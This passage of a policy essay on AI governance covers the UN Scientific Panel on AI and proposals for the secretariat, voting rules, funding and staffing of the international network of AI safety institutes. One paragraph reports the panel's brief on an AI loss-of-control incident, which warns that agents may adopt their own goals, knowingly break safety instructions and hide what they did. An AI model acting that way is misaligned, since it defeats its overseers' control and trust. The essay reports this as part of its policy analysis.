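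Choosing the members caused more trouble. The secretary-general proposed a list of 40, and the United States demanded a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

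The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, 139 days after the vote. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

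On 21 September the panel released its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack. The announcement, the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), lists three conditions that occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

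An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At that pace, an AI panel appointed in February 2026 would finish its first assessment in 2032 at the earliest. The UN panel is faster mainly because governments do not approve its text and because, as Oweke notes, its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Even so, people at a Brookings discussion were already talking about the Hugging Face breach on 23 July, so the panel's brief on it took at least two months, which is quick for an assessment but far too slow for a warning.

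The drawback of this speed is that no government has endorsed the findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Governments could then record their objections without rewriting the science. The idea is worth trying, although a government that feels no ownership of a report may not bother to write a footnote.

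The panel also needs to strengthen its own independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It includes no declarations of members' interests, although the founding resolution required candidates to disclose them when nominated. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of undue influence. They also criticise the report for relying heavily on developers' own tests while warning readers about them.

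The Network could help with that last problem, because the panel reviews existing research and runs no tests of its own. Every result an institute publishes gives the panel something to cite besides a company's account.

### Three possible forms

The Network could stay as it is, set up a small permanent secretariat, or become an organisation founded by treaty. The costs and delays in the table for the last two options are rough estimates.

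| | Informal group | Small secretariat | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Publishes agreed guidance and organises joint tests | Also runs proficiency tests, passes on alerts and keeps the log of restricted documents | Whatever governments grant, possibly including inspection |
| Yearly cost | Staff time at the coordinating institute | About $5 million | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars |
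| Delay before it starts | None | Six to twelve months | Several years, unless a disaster speeds things up |

Without a budget, the **informal group** has run three joint exercises and, in July 2026, completed its first guide. The AI Security Institute hopes the guide will make evaluations easier to compare, but it appeared 20 months after the Network's launch and leaves out tests of agents. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every five months, it grew sixteenfold over those 20 months.

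A secretariat could do the routine work that national institutes put off when they are busy. Twelve staff at $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year. Secure communications and outside security checks might add $1 million, and computing, translation and grants to poorer institutes another $1.6 million. The total would be $5 million a year, half the US centre's budget.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site by researchers from the think tank The Future Society, compares three ways to run a secretariat:

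- It could rotate among members, as the G7's presidency does. Each member would get a turn at setting the agenda, but priorities would shift and the staff would keep losing experience.
- A permanent office in one country would be more stable, but other members might suspect the host of running the Network for its own benefit.
- An organisation such as the UN or the OECD could host it, providing legal immunity, a wider reach and a way to collect money. It might also be slow, pay less attention to the most advanced models and find it harder to work with companies.

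The UN would be a difficult host while the United States objects to its role in AI. Its members may also have priorities other than safety. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The OECD would be easier for Washington to accept, but Kenya and Singapore are not members, and neither is China. An office in Singapore might be the best compromise, since Singapore's institute has helped lead the joint tests and the country has no frontier developer to protect.

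Adan and colleagues would give permanent posts to the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and rotate one to three others. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think tank paper funded by Microsoft, goes further by saying that members' influence should eventually match their contributions and that the United States should aim to earn the leading position.

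Weighting votes by contribution would reward members for doing more, but it could give one of them far too much power. CSIS put the UK institute's 2024 budget at about $65 million and most others at around $10 million. If votes had followed those budgets, the UK would have had about 42%. The US centre, which had no permanent leader by late 2026, shows why permanent posts are also risky. Members that contribute more could instead lead more projects, with each member keeping one vote.

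A **treaty body** could have powers that the other two lack, such as a right to inspect companies that do not volunteer. Belfield favours an international AI agency but expects governments to reach one only by gradual steps. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also proposes starting with better coordination among UN bodies, perhaps followed by a global platform with more power to implement decisions.

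Governments can found an organisation quickly if it demands little. In July 2026, a year after China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw few clear commitments. An agreement that let foreign inspectors test unreleased American and Chinese models would take much longer.

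### Which decisions need a vote?

CSIS described the Network's default in 2024 as consensus, or letting members opt in to whatever they choose. Consensus is hard to reach when many members might object. If each of ten members had a 10% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, at least one would object 65% of the time. Under a two-thirds rule, it would take four objections to block the proposal, which would happen about 1% of the time. Real governments coordinate their objections, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

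But outvoting a government does not make it cooperate. The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine after losing the Codex vote. Majority voting therefore works best for decisions that the losing side does not have to carry out.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Publishing an institute's own results, or sending an urgent alert | No permission |
| Starting a joint test | Agreement of the institutes taking part |
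| Publishing the results of a joint test | Majority of those taking part, with dissent printed alongside |
| Adopting guidance or definitions | Consensus for 60 days, then two-thirds, with objections recorded |
| Approving the budget | Two-thirds; last year's budget continues if the vote fails |
| Admitting a full member | Three-quarters |
| Suspending a member's access after a leak | Majority, without that member's vote |
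| Creating new duties for members | Consensus |

Institutes already publish some work without the others' approval. In 2026 the Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote an essay under its own name on a question the Network had left open. Institutes should also be free to publish test results without the others' approval, subject to the limits on secret information and dangerous methods. If members could veto each other's findings, a government could use the Network to suppress bad news about its own companies.

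Publishing dissenting views would also avoid a weakness that Tucker and colleagues found in the UN panel's report. The report presents a broad consensus and says only that "no member endorses every point". Readers need to know which points members disagreed about, and why.

The rule that last year's budget continues if governments cannot agree on a new one is meant to prevent a crisis like the IPCC's. A government could still block a budget increase, but it could not shut the Network down by refusing to agree.

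### Money with few strings

Adan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary contributions and later moving to a formula based on factors such as national income. Fixed dues would let a secretariat plan ahead, but parliaments may take years to approve them, and governments can still refuse to pay, as the United States did when it left the WHO.

As a sensible compromise, members could pledge money three years ahead and pay it into one pool. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding for the UN panel, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work. If Japan paid directly for a study of Japanese models, even an honest result would look suspicious.

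The Network should also cap each member's share. Under a formula based only on the size of economies, the United States would pay nearly half of the $5 million, and if it left, a reserve of $2.5 million would cover the gap for about a year. With a cap of 20%, it would pay $1 million, and the same reserve would last two and a half years. Middle-sized economies would have to make up the difference, but they can afford it at this scale, and Kenya's share would still be well under $50,000.

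Adan and colleagues would consider letting the Network take money from companies and charities for particular projects, provided it was more open about this funding. AI developers should not fund any part of the secretariat. Free computing and model access from developers are also gifts, so the Network should publish an estimate of their value.

### Whose staff are they?

National institutes could lend most of the secretariat's staff. This is cheap, and people who have recently run tests will be more useful than career administrators. But staff on loan may expect to return to their old jobs, which gives them a reason to please the government that sent them.

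A few rules would reduce this risk. The Network should pay the staff itself for at least two years, and take no more than three of the 12 from any one member. No one should lead work on a developer from their own country. The director should serve a single five-year term, so that they have no reason to campaign for reappointment.

Financial ties to industry create a different conflict of interest. Staff should not own shares in AI developers, and people who have worked for one should wait a year before testing its models. The rule on shares will put off some good candidates, because companies often pay their engineers partly in shares. The secretariat could give new recruits a few months to sell theirs.

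Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review them in confidence. The Network should publish its own, because outsiders already have to take its secret tests on trust. It also needs a committee that can remove someone from a project, since disclosure alone does not stop a conflict from affecting the work.

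### The White House and the US centre

These rules would protect the Network's own staff, but a government can still reorganise its national institute. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing The Information, that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

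A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The reason is plausible. A June 2026 executive order on early government access to frontier models had put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and given NIST only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether that access would connect to the centre's tests. Closer ties could help a worrying result reach someone who could act on it.

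An institute's risk of bias depends more on whether political officials can change or delay its findings, or choose which companies it tests, than on how close it is to power. Britain's institute is now in the Cabinet Office, but that does not by itself make it biased. The US centre had already stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have trouble noticing any interference. The US administration also promotes American AI abroad and, in June, forced Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount.

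The Network could not have stopped the plan, and should not tell a government where to place its officials. But it could require every member to state who can block or delay its results. The Network could then attach that statement to each of the member's results it shares. It could also give a lower confidence rating to any finding that no institute in another country had reproduced. An American result would then count for as much as before if the British or Japanese institute reproduced it.

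The plan is also a reason not to let any national institute hold the only copy of the Network's software, records or contact lists. If three officials leave one institute, the other nine members should be able to carry on the next day.

### What to build first

Most of this can be done without a treaty. Governments can start with cheap steps and make each larger step conditional on a specified event, so they do not have to agree on the network's final form in advance.

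| Step | What should trigger it |
|---|---|
| Decision rules, published declarations of interests, 24-hour contacts and a shared reference model | Nothing; the members can start at their next meeting |
| A secretariat and a pooled fund | Pledges that cover three years, from at least five members |
| Sharing restricted results | Three institutes pass an outside security check, and developers' contracts allow it |
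| A regular exchange with the UN panel | The panel publishes its rules for handling evidence and conflicts of interest |
| A treaty on reporting AI accidents | A serious cross-border incident, or a US-Chinese agreement on which incidents count |
| A treaty body with inspectors | The United States and China make a promise about frontier AI that each wants checked |

The obvious time to create the secretariat is when members decide whether to renew or replace Britain as coordinator. They will have to decide soon, because the AI Security Institute describes Britain as the coordinator "in 2026". If they cannot raise the money for a secretariat, Britain could continue as coordinator while two other institutes lend it staff.

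The Network should not come to depend on its exchange with the UN panel, because the panel may not last. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate at the session that begins in September 2027. If the panel closed, the institutes could send the same evidence to the International AI Safety Report.

Waiting for an accident before agreeing on a reporting treaty is risky because, as the UN panel's preliminary report warns, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Officials should therefore write the treaty now and let governments sign it when they are ready. Like the nuclear notification convention, it could take effect once three countries consent.

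The network should add inspectors last, because they have nothing to check until governments have made commitments. If the United States and China agreed, for example, not to train models above a certain size without outside tests, each would want proof that the other was complying. A secretariat that had spent several years running proficiency tests and protecting secrets could supply some of the first inspectors.
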